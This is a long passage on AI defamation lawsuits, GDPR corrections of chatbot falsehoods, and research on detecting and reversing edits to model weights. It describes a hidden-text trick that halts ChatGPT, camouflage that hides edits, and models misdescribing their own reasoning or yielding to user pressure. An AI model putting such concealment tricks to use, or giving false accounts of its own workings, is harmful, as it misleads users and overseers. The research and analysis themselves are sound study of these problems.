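Defamation law in the United States varies by state, within limits set by the Constitution. In general, the plaintiff must show that the defendant made a false statement of fact about him that would harm his reputation, that the statement reached someone else, that the defendant was at fault, and that harm followed. Lawyers call the second requirement *publication*, and one other reader is enough to meet it. If nobody but Starbuck had seen Gemma's answers, he would have no case.

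How much fault he must prove depends on whether he is a private person or a public figure. A private person usually has to show *negligence*, meaning that the defendant did not take reasonable care. A public figure has to show *actual malice*, which the Supreme Court defined in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) as knowing that the statement was false or recklessly disregarding whether it was. The term is misleading because the test concerns what the publisher believed about the statement's truth, regardless of any ill will. Masnick (2026) reported in *Supreme Court Decides Not To Destroy The First Amendment Just Yet* that the Court recently turned away an appeal that would have let it reconsider the rule.

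For the purposes of Google's motion, both sides accept that Starbuck is a public figure. At trial he would therefore have to prove actual malice by "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. Adams explains that a plaintiff suing an organisation must show that the particular people responsible for the publication had that state of mind.

This rule suits a newspaper, where a reporter writes a sentence and an editor approves it. Nobody at Google had read Gemma's story about eight women when the model generated it, so nobody there could have known it was false. A plaintiff can overcome this problem by showing either that the company had learned what its model was generating and let it continue, or that someone at the company had made the model generate it, and Starbuck alleges both.

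Google's motion did not depend on Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. In *Can AI Libel You?*, Volokh and Bambauer argue that the law does not protect text that an AI generates.

### Google's defence and the ruling

PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit* reports that Google publicly blamed hallucinations in Bard that it had addressed in 2023. That does not answer the complaint, since every statement at issue dates from 2025. Google also denied political bias and cited an unnamed independent study that found its model the least biased.

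In its motion to dismiss, Google argued that Starbuck had deliberately misused its tools to make them hallucinate and had failed "to name a single person who was actually misled" (Brittain, 2025, *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer’s AI defamation lawsuit*). It also argued that its tools carry warnings about mistakes, that nothing showed actual malice, and that he had not described any real damage.

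Adams rejected each argument, largely because of the stage the case had reached. At that stage, Delaware courts ask whether success is possible, a lower standard than the plausibility federal courts require, and Adams relied on it throughout. The warnings were not in the complaint, so she could not tell who had seen them or what they said. Google wanted her to apply Tennessee law, which requires proof of actual harm, but she found that Starbuck's account of his fear of attack was enough under either state's law.

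To show publication, Starbuck described two people who approached him in 2025. One was a woman whose mothers' group had looked him up while deciding whether to support his business causes, and the other believed he had joined the Capitol riot. He named neither, and his lawyer conceded at the hearing that Starbuck would probably need to find them. Adams accepted these encounters for now, but she relied on Gemini's figure of 2.8 million users to connect all 22 statements to readers. Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to believe one output of a system that, by his own account, constantly lied about him. Adams replied that she could not assume the system's output was always false. She wrote that it was possible Google's AI kept track of its users and had counted them correctly.

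She took the same approach to the alleged confession of bias. Before seeing any evidence, she would not rule out that Google's AI "can review and understand its own programming and design", had found that Google built it to defame people like Starbuck, and had reported this accurately. "Sensational as that theory may be", she kept it in the case as support for actual malice, and noted that both sides could revisit it after exchanging evidence.

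The lawyers' letters are a more ordinary way to reach the same result. Both predate all 22 statements. Adams had not seen them, but found it possible that they described the same accusations and reached the people responsible for Google's models, who then did nothing. This part of the case becomes much weaker if the letters turn out to be vague or if nobody outside the legal department read them.

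### Walters, Keene and the Meta settlement

Google relied heavily on *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia court decided in OpenAI's favour in May 2025. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. ChatGPT answered that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money from a gun-rights group while he was its treasurer. Walters had never been the group's treasurer, and the suit did not accuse him of anything.

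According to Yam News, the court gave three main reasons for its decision. Riehl had not believed the answer, and a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken it as fact. Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, or that he had suffered any damage. He had argued that OpenAI was at fault because it marketed its model as a research tool while knowing that it could hallucinate. The court held that this was not enough for actual malice, because he had no evidence "that anyone at OpenAI had any way of knowing" that this particular answer would probably be false. If other courts follow this reasoning, showing that a company knew its model invents crimes will not be enough to prove actual malice over a particular false accusation.

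Adams found *Walters* of little help to Google for now, since the Georgia judge had ruled after the parties had gathered evidence. She also noted that Walters had not accused OpenAI of lying on purpose or of ignoring earlier complaints. Google had cited no case on whether a general warning about mistakes protects a company that deliberately publishes a falsehood. It is hard to see why it should, since knowing that chatbots make errors doesn't alert a reader to errors that a company chose to make.

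*Keene v. Google*, in federal court in Chicago, is mostly about notice. James Keene, whose time as an FBI operative inspired the television series *Black Bird*, is suing over AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) describes his amended complaint of October 14. He alleges that in May 2025 Google's summaries described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. He complained at least three times that spring and summer, and says Google privately apologised and called it an unknown error. In June 2026, a summary again described him as serving a life sentence in a prison in Butner, North Carolina.

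The original mistake probably has an innocent explanation. Larry Hall, the suspected serial killer whom Keene befriended in prison for the FBI, is serving a life sentence at Butner, so the model seems to have merged the two men. That would not excuse repeating the mistake a year after Keene complained. Judge Thomas Durkin let part of the case proceed in September 2026. As a limited public figure, Keene will also have to prove actual malice. Google had argued that ordinary users would not take the summaries as fact because of the disclaimers, according to Mealey's *Google* (2026). Durkin found that the parties disagreed about whether a disclaimer had appeared.

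Before suing Google, Starbuck sued Meta. In *Robert Starbuck v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), he alleged that Meta's chatbot told people he had taken part in the Capitol riot. They settled in August 2025 for an undisclosed sum, and Starbuck agreed to advise Meta on political bias and hallucinations. Because of the settlement, no court examined how Meta's model came to make the claim.

However, the Meta case weakens one part of his theory about Google. Models from two rival companies falsely connected him with the same riot. The companies are unlikely to have planned the same lie, so similar training text is a more plausible cause. Google's models could also have got the story from news reports about the Meta lawsuit, if those reports were in their training data or search results by August.

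Other plaintiffs include companies. *Libel by Chatbot?* (Browning, 2026) also covers disputes brought by a solar installer and a car auctioneer. None of the five disputes Yam News followed had led to an award of damages by mid-November 2026.

### Is a chatbot's account of its own design evidence?

The law professor Eugene Volokh calls Gemini's supposed admissions "red herrings" in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (2025). He writes that an AI's statements about the facts or the law are not admissions by its maker, or even evidence that they are true. He takes the rest of the complaint more seriously, especially the allegation that Google kept publishing after its executives and lawyers knew.

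Gemini's alleged revelations support his view. A language model's weights don't change as it answers questions, so it cannot keep count of the people it has misled. It would need access to Google's usage records and a way to check each answer for lies about Starbuck. It also cannot observe what executives want. Even perfect insight into its own weights would not help, because they are numbers that don't record who chose the training data or why. Google could have given Gemini such information in its training text or its system prompt, but Starbuck does not allege that it did.

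The figure of 2,843,917 is also doubtful because the complaint places it among outputs from September but presents it as the total on October 22, when Starbuck filed suit. A real count would presumably have grown in the meantime.

In 2023, Starbuck asked Bard whether it had ever lied about him. The reply was that it had, and that Google had acknowledged the error and apologised to him. Starbuck says there was no apology. He treats Bard's statement about Google's conduct as another fabrication and a later chatbot statement about Google's motives as a confession, though both came from chatbots answering questions about themselves.

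Research on introspection slightly supports the judge's theory. In the Anthropic experiments described earlier, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and identified a planted concept about 20 percent of the time, and some models trained for the task did much better.

These results are far from what Starbuck needs, though. The researchers switched on a pattern while the model was running, so the model could detect a change from its normal state. A bias built in during training would be present in every conversation, leaving no normal state for comparison. The researchers also knew which concept they had planted, so they could check the model's answers. Even a correct report of the concept "dust" would not show who had planted it or why.

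Models also explain themselves wrongly when nothing has been planted in them. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in schools. It had learned from human writing how people explain addition, and it seems to have used that instead of a record of what it had done. Gemini's statement that it was "making this disclosure" to expose unethical behaviour reads very much like the many stories in human writing about whistleblowers inside technology companies.

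The wording of a question can produce this kind of answer. Anthropic also gave the same model a hard calculation with a wrong hint about the answer, and the model worked backwards from the hint to find steps that would justify it. In the FOE tests, Llama likewise gave way when a user challenged it. Starbuck's complaint includes another example, a question about how many victims he had, which presupposed that there were some. If the prompt on September 9 asked whether Google had deliberately built Gemini to smear conservatives, a yes would be weak evidence that it had. Starbuck's lawyers have the conversation and could publish all of it.

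Probability makes the point more exact. An answer counts as evidence of engineered bias only to the extent that a biased model would be more likely to give it than an unbiased one. Suppose someone starts out thinking that there is a 1 percent chance that Google did this. If a biased Gemini would confess to the same prompt 50 percent of the time, and an unbiased one 40 percent of the time, the confession raises the chance to

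(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.4) ≈ 0.012

or 1.2 percent. Now suppose, generously, that Gemini could detect its own bias as well as Claude Opus 4.1 detected injected concepts. Claude raised no false alarms in 100 trials, but that is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 percent. With a 20 percent chance of a true confession and a 3 percent chance of a false one, the result is still only about 6 percent.

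The 50 and 40 percent figures are made up, but researchers could measure the second. They could give Gemini the same prompt with other names, such as those of a liberal activist, a footballer and a nonexistent person, and count how often it generates a confession to a plot against each. If confessions were as common for the footballer as for Starbuck, his quotation would be worthless as evidence. If they appeared only for critics of Google, someone should find out why, although the cause might still be training text in which such people accuse Google of bias.

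### What an edit log would prove

A deliberate edit would change the case because it would supply the knowledge that was missing in *Walters*. Someone at Google would have chosen the false content before any user asked about Starbuck, so Starbuck would not need to show that a letter had reached the responsible person. He could also attribute the malice to whoever made or approved the edit.

The kind of edit would matter. If an engineer had trained Gemma to state that Starbuck was convicted of assault, knowing that he was not, that would come very close to the legal definition of actual malice. If the engineer had instead trained it to be harsh about conservatives, they might not have expected it to produce a story about a shooting in a parking lot, and Starbuck would have to argue that creating such a model was reckless. An employee might also have acted alone, as xAI said of Grok's instruction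 about Musk and Trump. Google would then dispute whether it was liable for that employee's actions.

Private plaintiffs have to prove less than public figures do. If Google had tried to correct Keene's biography and carelessly copied in details of Hall's life, nobody would have known the result was false, but a private person might still win by showing negligence.

At present, the main way to find out whether any bias was deliberate is discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant documents. Starbuck's lawyers can ask for training records, system prompts and internal messages. But Google wrote and stored those records itself, so its opponents may doubt that they are complete. With an edit log of the kind described in a later section, Google could add entries but could not change or remove them without detection. The table shows what such a log might establish if it covered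 training, prompts and filters as well as direct changes to the weights.

| What the log shows | Did Google plant the falsehoods? | Did Google ignore warnings? |
|---|---|---|
| Before August 14, 2025, someone tied Starbuck's name to invented crimes | Strong evidence that it did | Hardly matters |
| Someone made the model harsher about conservatives in general | Suggests bias, but not knowledge of each falsehood | No bearing |
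| After the July 31 letter, someone tried to stop the accusations and failed | Evidence against | Google acted, perhaps carelessly |
| Nobody made any change concerning Starbuck | Strong evidence against | Suggests that Google did nothing |

The last row shows why Google might not welcome a log even if it never planted false statements about Starbuck. An empty log would help clear Google of that charge, but it would also help Starbuck show that Google did nothing to correct the statements. In *Keene*, entries from the summer of 2025 could show whether engineers tried and failed to fix the summaries or apologised and did nothing more, which matters a lot to a claim of recklessness.

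A log could also make companies more wary of correcting errors, since each correction would record that they knew about the error. American evidence rules generally stop a plaintiff from using a later fix to prove earlier fault. That protection is less clear when the falsehoods continue, because a fix made after the first false statement could show what the company knew before it made later ones.

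A partial substitute for tamper evidence already exists for some of the statements about Starbuck. Google released Gemma's weights, so an expert who identified the right version could ask it the same questions today. If it made the same kinds of accusations with no hidden instructions, the cause would be in the weights rather than in a system prompt or filter. The expert could then try hundreds of other names to see whether Starbuck's results were unusual. The test would not show why the weights turned out that way, and it would not work for Gemini, whose weights Google has not released.

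The law could also handle such disputes without asking about anyone's state of mind. The Regulatory Review's *What Starbuck v. Google Reveals About AI Liability* compares AI companies to the credit bureaus of the 1960s, which also portrayed themselves as passive compilers of information that they could not check. Courts mostly sided with the bureaus, but in 1970 Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act. It required them to follow reasonable procedures for accuracy, disclose their sources, and reinvestigate or delete disputed items, whether or not anyone had acted with malice. James Andrews, a professor of business administration, argues in the article that AI needs similar rules.

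The comparison fits Keene's complaint, since he wanted someone to check an error and fix it. It is less useful for tracing where an error came from. A credit bureau could name the shop that had reported an unpaid bill, but as Andrews points out, the accusations against Starbuck have no such source. If Gemma invented them, even complete records of its training text would not reveal one.

Starbuck is seeking at least $15 million in damages, plus punitive damages, and an order barring Google's AI from repeating any statement about him that the court finds defamatory. To comply with the order, Google would have to retrain its models, give them instructions about Starbuck or filter their answers. Each of these would alter what Google's AI tells people about him, which is what he accuses Google of doing secretly.

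## Holmen and the blocked names: corrections that people ask for

Starbuck wants a court to stop Google's AI from repeating falsehoods about him. Europeans can ask for something similar without suing, because data protection law gives them a right to accurate data about themselves. Some of them have good reasons both to want an edit and to keep it private.

### ChatGPT's story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen

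In August 2024, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen in Norway, asked ChatGPT who he was. ChatGPT answered that he was serving 21 years in prison for murdering two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, and trying to murder a third. It said the two boys' bodies had been found in a pond near their home in Trondheim. Nobody had accused Holmen of a crime, but he does come from Trondheim and has three sons, and the age gap between his sons was roughly right.

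On March 20, 2025, noyb (2025), a privacy group based in Vienna, filed a complaint on Holmen's behalf with Norway's data protection authority. It asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output and fine-tune its model to give accurate results about him. It also wanted OpenAI to restrict its use of his data during the investigation, and suggested a fine.

Holmen had already complained to OpenAI and received what noyb calls a "template-answer". After the filing, OpenAI told the BBC that it was reviewing the complaint, and that the complaint concerned a version of ChatGPT it had since improved by adding web search (BBC, *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*). noyb accepts that ChatGPT stopped calling Holmen a murderer once it could search for him, but objects that the false data may still be in the model (noyb, *AI hallucinations*, 2025).

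It is unclear why ChatGPT gave this answer. The Decoder reported that noyb searched newspaper archives and found nothing linking Holmen's name to a murder. Holmen had asked about his brother earlier the same day and received several other false stories, and noyb concedes that these questions could have influenced the answer. Noyb published a screenshot of the accusation but not the whole conversation, and claimed to have reproduced the story from other accounts without sharing evidence. The Decoder could not get ChatGPT or four other chatbots to repeat it, though by then OpenAI had changed the model. Hallucination is the most likely explanation, but only OpenAI has the records to check.

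The complaint has moved slowly. noyb argued that Norway could decide it alone because OpenAI's American company controls the model and its Dublin office mostly does sales. But by June 30, 2025, the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) was the lead authority, and in late November 2026 noyb's case page still listed the complaint as pending, with no later entry. noyb had already complained in Austria in April 2024 about a wrong date of birth for a public figure, presumably its founder Max Schrems, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* records that this complaint also went to Ireland, reaching a complaint-handling unit at the DPC in January 2025, and it was still pending that December.

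### What EU law lets people ask for

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies in the EU and in Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. It covers personal data, which the Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) defines as any information about a living person who is identified or identifiable. Several of its articles matter here:

- Article 5(1)(d) requires companies to keep personal data accurate and to take "every reasonable step" to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay.
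- Article 15 lets people obtain a copy of the data a company holds about them.
- Article 16 lets them have inaccurate data corrected.
- Article 17 lets them have data erased in some circumstances, with exceptions that include freedom of expression.
- Article 21 lets them object to some uses of their data.

A bank can meet these duties by looking up a customer's record and changing it, but a model has no such record, as one Dutch complaint illustrates. In June 2023, someone asked OpenAI for a copy of all the personal data about them that it had used for training. According to the Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025), OpenAI replied that its training data had no index of people. It could search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, but this would not find every passage about the person. OpenAI searched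 for the person's email address, found nothing, and promised to filter their verified data out of future training runs. The complainant had earlier said they were dissatisfied but did not answer the Commission's last letter, so the Commission closed the case as settled.

OpenAI now has a form for people who want information about themselves removed from ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* asks them for proof of identity, links to the chats and reasons. Staff then weigh privacy against the public interest, considering whether the person has a public role and how old the information is. OpenAI warns that it cannot independently investigate disputed facts. A successful request stops the information from appearing in ChatGPT's answers, but the page does not promise to change the model. For corrections, OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026)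 promises only to consider requests in light of the law and "the technical capabilities of our models".

It is unclear whether the GDPR covers a crime that a model has made up. In *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (October 2026), Jansen asked whether every hallucinated statement about an identifiable person is personal data, and proposed that this depends on whether the statement appears fictional or factual. A story in which Holmen slays a dragon might then fall outside the GDPR, but the murder story reads like a news report. This distinction seems sensible, because a right to correct inaccurate data would be of little use if a statement stopped being personal data because it was false.

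In a decision on ChatGPT published in December 2024, Italy's regulator found that OpenAI had broken the accuracy rule and several others, fined the company €15 million and ordered a six-month public information campaign (Chiara, 2025). OpenAI said it would appeal.

### Do a model's weights contain personal data?

If the weights contain personal data, Holmen may be able to demand a change to the model itself. If they don't, his rights extend only to ChatGPT's output, and a filter might be enough.

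Hamburg's data protection authority took the second view in a discussion paper in July 2024. It reasoned that training breaks text into tokens and keeps only statistical relationships between them, so a language model stores no personal data. It argued that a correct detail about someone in an answer would not prove otherwise, since the model could have produced it by chance. On this view, people can exercise their rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs but not over the model.

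The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, disagreed in December 2024. Its Opinion 28/2024, requested by the Irish regulator, rejects the assumption that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. Regulators have to judge each model separately. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that someone could extract personal data from it or obtain such data by asking it questions, using any means reasonably likely to be used. Under the opinion, a regulator could order a company to erase a model in a serious case.

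For famous people, the Board's view fits the evidence better. A model has no single entry for Angela Merkel's mother tongue but can still give it reliably, so anyone can obtain such data by asking. Holmen's case is harder because the accusation that he killed his sons may not have existed until ChatGPT generated it. A model may have learned his home town, but if nobody ever wrote the accusation, it is unclear even under the Board's test what the weights would have contained for OpenAI to correct.

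Later rulings leave both views open. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that data stripped of names may be personal for one holder and not for another, depending on who can realistically identify the people concerned. That could help a company that holds only a model's weights, but a chatbot that answers questions about a full name still links information to that person. Two copyright rulings that November reached opposite conclusions on whether models contain their training material. A Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained song lyrics because simple prompts reproduced them, while the High Court in London held that the image model Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy because it did not store the pictures used to train it. Neither court applied the GDPR, but the Munich court's reasoning is close to the Board's.

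Lawmakers may settle the question first. In September 2026, noyb publicised a leaked proposal from Ireland, which then held the presidency of the Council of the EU. According to noyb, the proposal would put AI companies' interests ahead of Europeans' fundamental rights.

### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". It would start to answer, wipe the text and display "I'm unable to produce a response", according to a news report archived by the AI Incident Database. Users soon found five other names with the same effect. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) and Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* looked for reasons:

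- Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue OpenAI. As Fortune (2023) reported, ChatGPT had listed him among those found guilty in a bribery case at Note Printing Australia, a banknote printer, when his lawyers said he had reported the bribes.
- Jonathan Turley, an American law professor, had complained in a blog post, quoted by 404 Media, that ChatGPT had reported an invented claim of sexual harassment against him and cited a Washington Post article that did not exist. He told the site that he had not sued and that OpenAI had never contacted him.
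- Guido Scorza, then a board member of Italy's data protection authority, had posted about using the GDPR to make ChatGPT delete his data.
- Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, had not complained or asked for a block.
- David Faber had no known dispute with OpenAI.
- David Mayer could be any of hundreds of people. Techdirt suspected a theatre historian whom terrorist watch lists had confused with a militant using that name.

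OpenAI first stated that ChatGPT might withhold some information about people to protect their privacy. It then said that a tool had "mistakenly flagged" David Mayer's name, and unblocked it. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that the other names stayed blocked. A spokesman declined to discuss individual cases, according to another article in the AI Incident Database. Ars Technica concluded that OpenAI had built a filter for Hood in 2023 and added other people after similar complaints. Techdirt objected that much of this was speculation. Ars Technica's explanation fits Hood, Turley and probably Scorza, but not Zittrain. ChatGPT also didn't block Mark Walters, even though he had sued.

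Outsiders worked out where OpenAI had intervened. Willison (2024) noted that the names caused no trouble in the API. A change to the model's weights would have affected both the API and the ChatGPT app, so separate software in the app must have been stopping the answers.

The filter caused problems for people who had not requested a correction. A teacher with a pupil named David Mayer could not use ChatGPT to sort a class list. The filter also blocked true information about Hood along with the false claim, so nobody could learn from ChatGPT that he had helped expose the bribery. Without an explanation for the block, some users invented and spread a theory that it protected David Mayer de Rothschild, a member of the banking family. Ars Technica found no evidence for the theory.

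The filter also gave strangers a way to interfere with ChatGPT. Riley Goodside, who worked at the data company Scale AI, put "David Mayer" in faint type on a picture of a maths problem. ChatGPT read the name and stopped, and a user who missed the writing would not have known why. Ars Technica warned that a website's owner could use the same trick to keep ChatGPT from reading a page. For example, a company could add a blocked name to an embarrassing legal notice so that ChatGPT could not summarise it, though people could still read it.

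Hood's case suggests that a block was not the only option. He dropped his claim in early 2024, mainly because of the cost, according to Yam News. By then, a newer version of ChatGPT described him correctly, while the older one returned an error. Yet in December 2024 the app still stopped at his name. The filter may have remained after the mistake it was meant to hide had been fixed, and since OpenAI had never announced it, nobody outside the company could ask when it would be reviewed.

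Users discovered these edits because the filter was crude. If the software had replaced each answer with "I don't have information about this person", most people would have believed it. OpenAI's current removal page does not mention telling users when it has withheld something.

### Filter, weight edit or retraining

An operator that agrees to correct a false statement can block the answer, edit the weights or train the model again.

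| Remedy | What happens to the falsehood | Main drawback | What outsiders can notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter | The model can still generate it, but users do not see it | Can block namesakes and true statements | An error message is obvious; a smooth replacement is not |
| Weight edit | The model usually gives the new answer | Can disturb other answers about the person | The change shows up if they have the weights from before and after |
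| Retraining | It may disappear if it came from the training data | Slow and expensive | Nearly every weight changes, so the correction is lost among the rest |

noyb rejects filters as a remedy. In the birthday dispute, OpenAI told it that the company could only block data on certain prompts and could not correct it. noyb answers that the GDPR applies to data inside a company's systems just as much as to data it shares, so hiding an error from users doesn't correct it. A public figure whose birthday ChatGPT refuses to give has not received a correction either. But this argument assumes that the model holds a wrong fact, which may be true of a birthday and is doubtful for Holmen's murders. If ChatGPT made up the story in reply to one conversation, preventing similar answers may be all that anyone can do.

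A filter can also protect people quickly, and OpenAI could have blocked the murder story on the day Holmen reported it. A better filter than the one for David Mayer would block the name only when it appeared with the accusation, so other people called Holmen would not be affected. But it would have to detect the accusation in different wordings and languages, and it would protect him only in the products that used it. Programmers using the API could still receive the accusation, as they could with the blocked names.

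heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* asserts that providers can only forbid certain answers and cannot delete data afterwards. That is too pessimistic about weight edits, since ROME and its successors do replace facts without full retraining. They would be risky for someone like Holmen, though. An edit may not hold when a question uses another name for him, and, as in the FOE tests, it can spoil other answers about the same person. A careless edit to remove the murders might leave a new falsehood about Holmen's job. Newer methods do less damage, but someone would have to test the edited model on many questions about him, and he might reasonably not want engineers compiling them.

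Noyb treats full retraining as the standard for certainty, but even retraining may not prevent false claims about Holmen. If OpenAI removed every page that mentions him and trained a new model, that model would have even less information about him and could generate another invented crime. Retraining works better when the error came from a false newspaper article in the old model's training data, but it costs far too much to do for one person. An operator can reasonably wait to add corrections until it trains its next model, as OpenAI promised the Dutch complainant, and use a narrow filter in the meantime.

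The best remedy for a hallucination about a person may be to train the model to respond that it has no information about unfamiliar names. This training would not need to mention Holmen, and it would protect him and everyone else about whom little has been written. Web search seems to have helped in his case, but if ChatGPT looks him up today, it will find articles about a chatbot that called him a murderer.

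### How a correction can expose the person who asked for it

An edit log would let outsiders see that OpenAI had changed ChatGPT's answers about Holmen. If the log were public, its entry might read "Arve Hjalmar Holmen: removed claim that he murdered his children". Anyone could then find the accusation under his name in an official document, long after it had disappeared from ChatGPT's answers, and might believe it. In noyb's announcement, Holmen said that some people think "there is no smoke without fire", and that what scared him most was that someone could read ChatGPT's answer and believe it.

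Even if a log of corrections left out the accusations, its list of names would reveal who had asked for something to be removed, and employers or ex-partners could go looking for the reason. The blocked names drew this kind of attention without any log. Once users had the list, they searched the past of everyone on it, and news outlets again reported a historian's old trouble with terrorist watch lists.

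A tamper-evident log is also hard to reconcile with a right to erasure. If Holmen later wanted his entry deleted, OpenAI would have to refuse or leave the log showing signs of tampering. This objection has some precedent. In 2022, Spain's data protection authority fined Google €10 million, partly for passing people's removal requests to Lumen, an American archive of such requests. The regulator reasoned that sending a removal request to a public database defeated the purpose of the request.

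Holmen chose to go public, giving noyb his name and the BBC his photograph. Most people who ask for corrections don't, and a rule that exposed them would discourage them from asking.

A private log avoids much of this harm. Under its privacy policy, OpenAI already keeps an audit record of each erasure request to verify that it complied. A regulator could inspect these records, but OpenAI writes and stores them, so an outsider who distrusts the company has little reason to trust them. Privacy is also a weaker argument when the person holds power. A candidate could ask OpenAI to remove a true report of an old conviction as no longer relevant. OpenAI would weigh the public interest privately, and voters would not learn that it had made a decision. Publishing totals, as Google does for removals from its search results, would show how common removals are but not whether a senator had obtained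 one. A later section covers logs that record an edit but conceal the person's name.

Even without a log, the edit may reveal who the person is. In early 2026, iHLS's *Think You Erased It?* reported that edited models can carry "fingerprints" of the information an editor tried to remove. The report was based on *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* by Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), who studied ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit. These are called "locate-then-edit" methods because they first find the weights that matter for a fact and then change them.

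The leak occurs because the change these methods make to the weights carries a copy of the subject's key. In the earlier toy example, changing the first man on the moon from Armstrong to Gagarin added the matrix [[−1,0],[1,0]] to the weights. Both of its rows are multiples of (1,0), the key that stood for "first man who landed on the moon". The pattern is harder to see in a real model, but Sun and colleagues proved that it survives in the difference between the old and new weights. That difference also reveals how many facts the editor changed in a batch.

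The researchers could then work out which names from a list of candidates an editor had targeted. On Llama 3 with eight billion weights, they recovered more than 99 percent of the edited subjects in a standard set of test facts. They could usually also tell roughly what the edit was about, because an edited model assigns unusually high probability to its answer to the edited question. The questions they recovered were on average 88 percent similar in meaning to the real ones. Someone who knows both the name and the question can ask the old model and read the answer that the editor wanted to remove.

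The main attack requires more than chat access. The attacker has the weights from before and after the edit, knows which method the editor used, and has lists that include the right name and the right question. OpenAI does not release the weights of the models behind ChatGPT, so only an insider or someone who stole the weights could attack a correction for Holmen this way. The danger is greater for open models such as Gemma. If Google published a corrected version, anyone who had kept the old one could compare the two. The old version already contained the sensitive information, but finding it among billions of weights would have been hopeless without the edit to show where to look.

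The same property makes these edits more tamper-evident, because comparing the model with a reference copy may reveal whose facts someone altered. This helps a senator who suspects that a republished model gives false information about her, but it can harm a private person whose address a developer has tried to remove.

Sun and colleagues also designed a defence called "subspace camouflage", which mixes decoys into the weight change so that the comparison points to the wrong subjects. They report that the edits still work about as well and that the attack becomes much less accurate. A developer could use this defence to protect someone like Holmen, but someone who had planted a lie about a senator could also use it to hide whom the edit was about.

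## The Marburg experiments: finding and undoing edits in the weights

Sun and colleagues could tell who an edit was about because they had the model's weights from before and after it. Someone who downloads a suspicious copy of a model may have only the altered weights. In a line of research centred on Marburg University in Germany, researchers study how much they can learn from those weights alone: whether an editor has changed a given fact, what answer the editor put in, and what the model answered before.

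### Detecting an edited fact

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Has this Fact been Edited?*, trained a classifier to tell edited facts from facts a model had learned in training. They used two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, and four editing methods. ROME and MEMIT change the middle layers, while MEND and the similar MALMEN mostly change later ones. With each method, they attempted 1,000 edits from zsRE, a standard collection of questions and answers, and 1,000 from CounterFact, a standard collection of false facts. They kept only the edits that still worked when they reworded the question.

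Just before the model answers, the classifier takes the last layer's activations at the end of the question and the probabilities of the 1,000 most likely next tokens. AdaBoost, a standard algorithm, then builds a series of simple rules, each focused on the examples that earlier rules got wrong, and combines their votes. The classifier needed little training data, with 63 edited facts and 63 unedited ones in each test.

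The F1 scores below combine precision (the share of flagged facts that had been edited) with recall (the share of edited facts that the classifier flagged). The last row is a control that uses an unedited model.

| Editing method | GPT-J, zsRE | GPT-J, CounterFact | GPT2-XL, zsRE | GPT2-XL, CounterFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.0 | 90.7 | 96.6 | 92.7 |
| MEMIT | 88.7 | 77.9 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
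| MEND | 81.4 | 59.4 | 72.5 | 53.6 |
| MALMEN | 76.0 | 62.0 | 70.4 | 67.7 |
| None | 48.0 | 46.2 | 49.8 | 49.6 |

ROME edits are the easiest to detect because they make the model unusually confident in the new answer. Classifiers using only the probabilities had F1 scores of 89 to 96 on ROME edits, so an investigator might not need the activations. MEND edits are harder to distinguish because they also raise the model's confidence in unedited facts. On GPT2-XL and CounterFact, a classifier using only the probabilities caught 91.5 percent of MEND edits, but 39 percent of the facts it flagged were unedited.

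Youssef and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate, but one can be calculated from their precision and recall scores if the test sets contained equal numbers of edited and unedited facts, as the control scores suggest. For ROME, the classifier would then have wrongly flagged between 1.4 and 8.7 percent of unedited facts. A senator who put 300 questions about herself to an unedited copy of the model would get about 4 to 26 false alarms, so she could not treat one flagged answer as proof of tampering.

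The classifier also needs training examples that roughly resemble the edits it has to detect. It carried over well from an edited GPT-J to a version further trained to follow instructions. It did worse when the researchers trained it on one collection of facts and tested it on the other. For ROME, F1 stayed between 83 and 91. For MALMEN, classifiers trained on zsRE and tested on CounterFact had F1 scores of 25.9 on GPT-J and 6.8 on GPT2-XL. *Has this Fact been Edited?* leaves open how well a classifier trained on one editing method detects another.

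Somebody must also supply the list of facts to check. This is a serious obstacle for a website that wants to screen every uploaded model, but less of one for a person worried about her own name, because she can write the list herself. She will also recognise a false answer without a classifier, but she wants to know whether an editor put it there or the model made it up. The experiments don't quite answer that, because they compared edited facts with unedited facts in general, not with false answers that an unedited model gives confidently.

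### Reading the planted answer from the weights

To do without a list, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, built EditScope, which tries to read the inserted answer from the altered matrix alone. Normally a model's weights stay fixed while the text changes. EditScope reverses this arrangement, so that the text stays fixed and the matrix changes:

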